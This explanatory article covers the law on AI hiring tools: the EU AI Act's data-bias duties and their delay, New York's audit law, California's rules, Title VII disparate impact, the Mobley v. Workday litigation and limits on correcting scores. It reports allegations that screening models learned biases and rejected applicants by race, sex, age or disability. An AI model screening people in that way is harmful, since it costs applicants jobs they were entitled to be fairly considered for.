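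The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk because such software can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*. Companies that develop these systems will have to meet standards for the data they train and test them on. The requirements in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* include assessing whether there is enough suitable data, examining it for possible biases, and taking appropriate measures to prevent or reduce any bias found.

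These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). For stand-alone systems, which include most hiring tools, the duties now start on December 2, 2027, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The amended text still requires high-quality data, as the European Commission's *Article 10* shows.

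Even when the duty applies, it may not cover the web text used to pretrain a language model. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can examine its own fine-tuning examples and hiring records, but it usually has no access to the pretraining data. It is unclear how far Article 10 makes the vendor responsible for that data, and no court can settle the question before the duty starts.

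Article 53 of the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train each model. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each.

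Such a list could confirm that a model was trained on a large discussion board, but it won't show which pages survived filtering or how often "engineer" appeared near "he". Small extremist sites could also fall outside the top 10%. Developers must keep more detailed records, including any methods they used to detect bias in the data, but they only have to give these to regulators on request.

Checking a tool for racial bias can require data about people's race, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Omnibus widens the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary, according to Mondaq and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Comparing selection rates among real applicants requires their data, unlike a paired test with invented applicants, so a company has a stronger argument for collecting sensitive data when it wants to monitor a tool already in use.

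### Who must test the results

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits of a hiring tool's results but not of its training data. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

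The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone sue. The city's rules cover only tools whose output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgment. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply because a recruiter has the final say, even if that recruiter nearly always follows the software. An audit may also pool data from several employers, which can hide the differences between positions that Bommasani and colleagues found.

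In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. They couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer uses a tool that the law covers. Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. However, employers run little risk of being fined if nobody looks for violations.

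The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

California's employment rules, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated tools. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026) explains that employers remain responsible for discriminatory results even when an outside vendor developed or ran the tool. The rules don't require bias testing, but they allow a court to consider whether an employer tested its tool, how well and how recently it did so, and how it responded to the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

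In California, the incentive to test is therefore stronger than the formal duty to do so. In July 2026, state legislators were considering bills that would require testing and disclosure, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and the person suing has to show intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but screens out one group much more than another without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

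An employer commits disparate treatment if it tells its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges because they are probably Black. Using software that rewards words men use more often on their résumés may cause a disparate impact.

A disparate impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, can have three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it caused a significant disparity.
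2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity.

Disparate impact is a more natural claim than intentional discrimination when a model has picked up a bias from web text, because no one chose the result. The applicant has to show that using the tool caused the disparity, but not which pages or stage of training produced the bias. A court could therefore find a hiring tool unlawful without determining whether racist or sexist web content caused the bias.

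### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, from which software could infer his race and sex.

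In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software vendor can be directly liable under anti-discrimination law as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. She rejected Workday's argument that it was only a software vendor and that the law didn't cover it. A company that sells a spreadsheet isn't an agent just because an employer uses it to filter out older applicants, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

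To explain why this matters, Lin imagined a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so it couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be.

Lin allowed the disparate impact claims for race, age and disability to continue. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had given no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. She noted, citing an appeals court, that knowing about a discriminatory effect isn't enough to prove intent.

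The ruling is important for vendors, but the court made no finding about how the software behaves. The court was deciding a motion to dismiss, which Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes as a legal "So what?" The judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim.

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The order didn't cover the race or disability claims, and its main effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants about the suit. To obtain it, Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that a common policy affected everyone in the group. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

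The plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that the California claims could go ahead even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also let stand a claim that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had added it without permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

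The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to turn the case into a class action, which could cover millions of people. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to split the age group into individual suits. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

### The evidence so far

Mobley argued in 2024 that many different employers had rejected him and all of them used Workday. That argument now looks weaker. In the November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the plaintiffs applied to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 that hadn't, and reported the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence.

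If that is right, the disputed features can't explain most of the rejections, but they could still be unfair. Most applications fail anyway, so one person's record could be a long list of rejections whether or not a tool had noticeably lowered their chances. Detecting the effect would require selection rates for many applicants at employers that used the features.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting such data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers. She also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday says the plaintiffs'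 expert gave no opinion on whether its tools caused any disparity.

Workday's spokesperson said in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that the company tests its products rigorously and that the products consider only job qualifications. The plaintiffs can't check those tests. The privilege ruling may encourage other companies to run their bias tests through lawyers, which would leave applicants and researchers with less evidence. A public audit like New York's would avoid this problem.

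No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or where any bias came from. The complaint alleges that algorithms available through Workday learned from employers' existing staff and so favour similar applicants, much as Amazon's abandoned program did. It doesn't blame web text. Workday disputes the allegation, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). It also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, so a finding about one feature might not apply to the others.

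### The federal retreat and the states' response

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024. It cited its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI tools but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority they legally could. That September the EEOC told its staff to close most of its open disparate impact complaints.

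However, an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue on their own, as Mobley has. But they lose the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records and pay for the investigation. This loss matters more with AI than with a written rule, because a rejected applicant often doesn't know that an employer used a tool, let alone how it scored other people. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold try to avoid this problem by demanding disclosure, which doesn't require them to prove bias.

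Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended, and from using postcodes as a proxy for race. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Employers that hire nationwide still have good reason to measure disparate impact, whatever the federal agencies do.

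### Why correcting scores can be unlawful

Even when an employer finds a gap between groups, Title VII prohibits it from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991 to stop "race norming", in which public employment offices ranked applicants only against others of their own racial group.

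Suppose a tool scores applicants out of 100 and the employer interviews everyone who gets at least 70. Half of the men pass but only 35% of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.7. Lowering the cut-off to 66 for women might let half of them pass and raise the ratio to 1. But a woman with 68 would then get an interview while a man with 68 wouldn't, purely because of sex. The employer could instead lower the cut-off for everyone, or remove a criterion that doesn't predict performance and rescore all the applicants.

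Whether an employer can lawfully correct a test also depends on when it does so. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well, and that fear of a lawsuit didn't justify it without strong evidence that the city would have lost. The Court accepted, however, that before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to all groups.

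Deleting names, choosing a less biased model and rebalancing training text before launch look much safer legally than changing results afterwards. The activation edit that Karvonen and Marks tested is harder to classify. It applies one formula to every résumé, but the size of the adjustment depends on the race and gender the model infers. A court could see that as removing discrimination or as adjusting results by race, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

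The same law protects applicants from majority groups, including the men whom many recent models mark down. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII doesn't require members of a majority group to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. A man who loses an interview because a model prefers women's names can therefore sue on the same terms as a woman rejected because of her sex.
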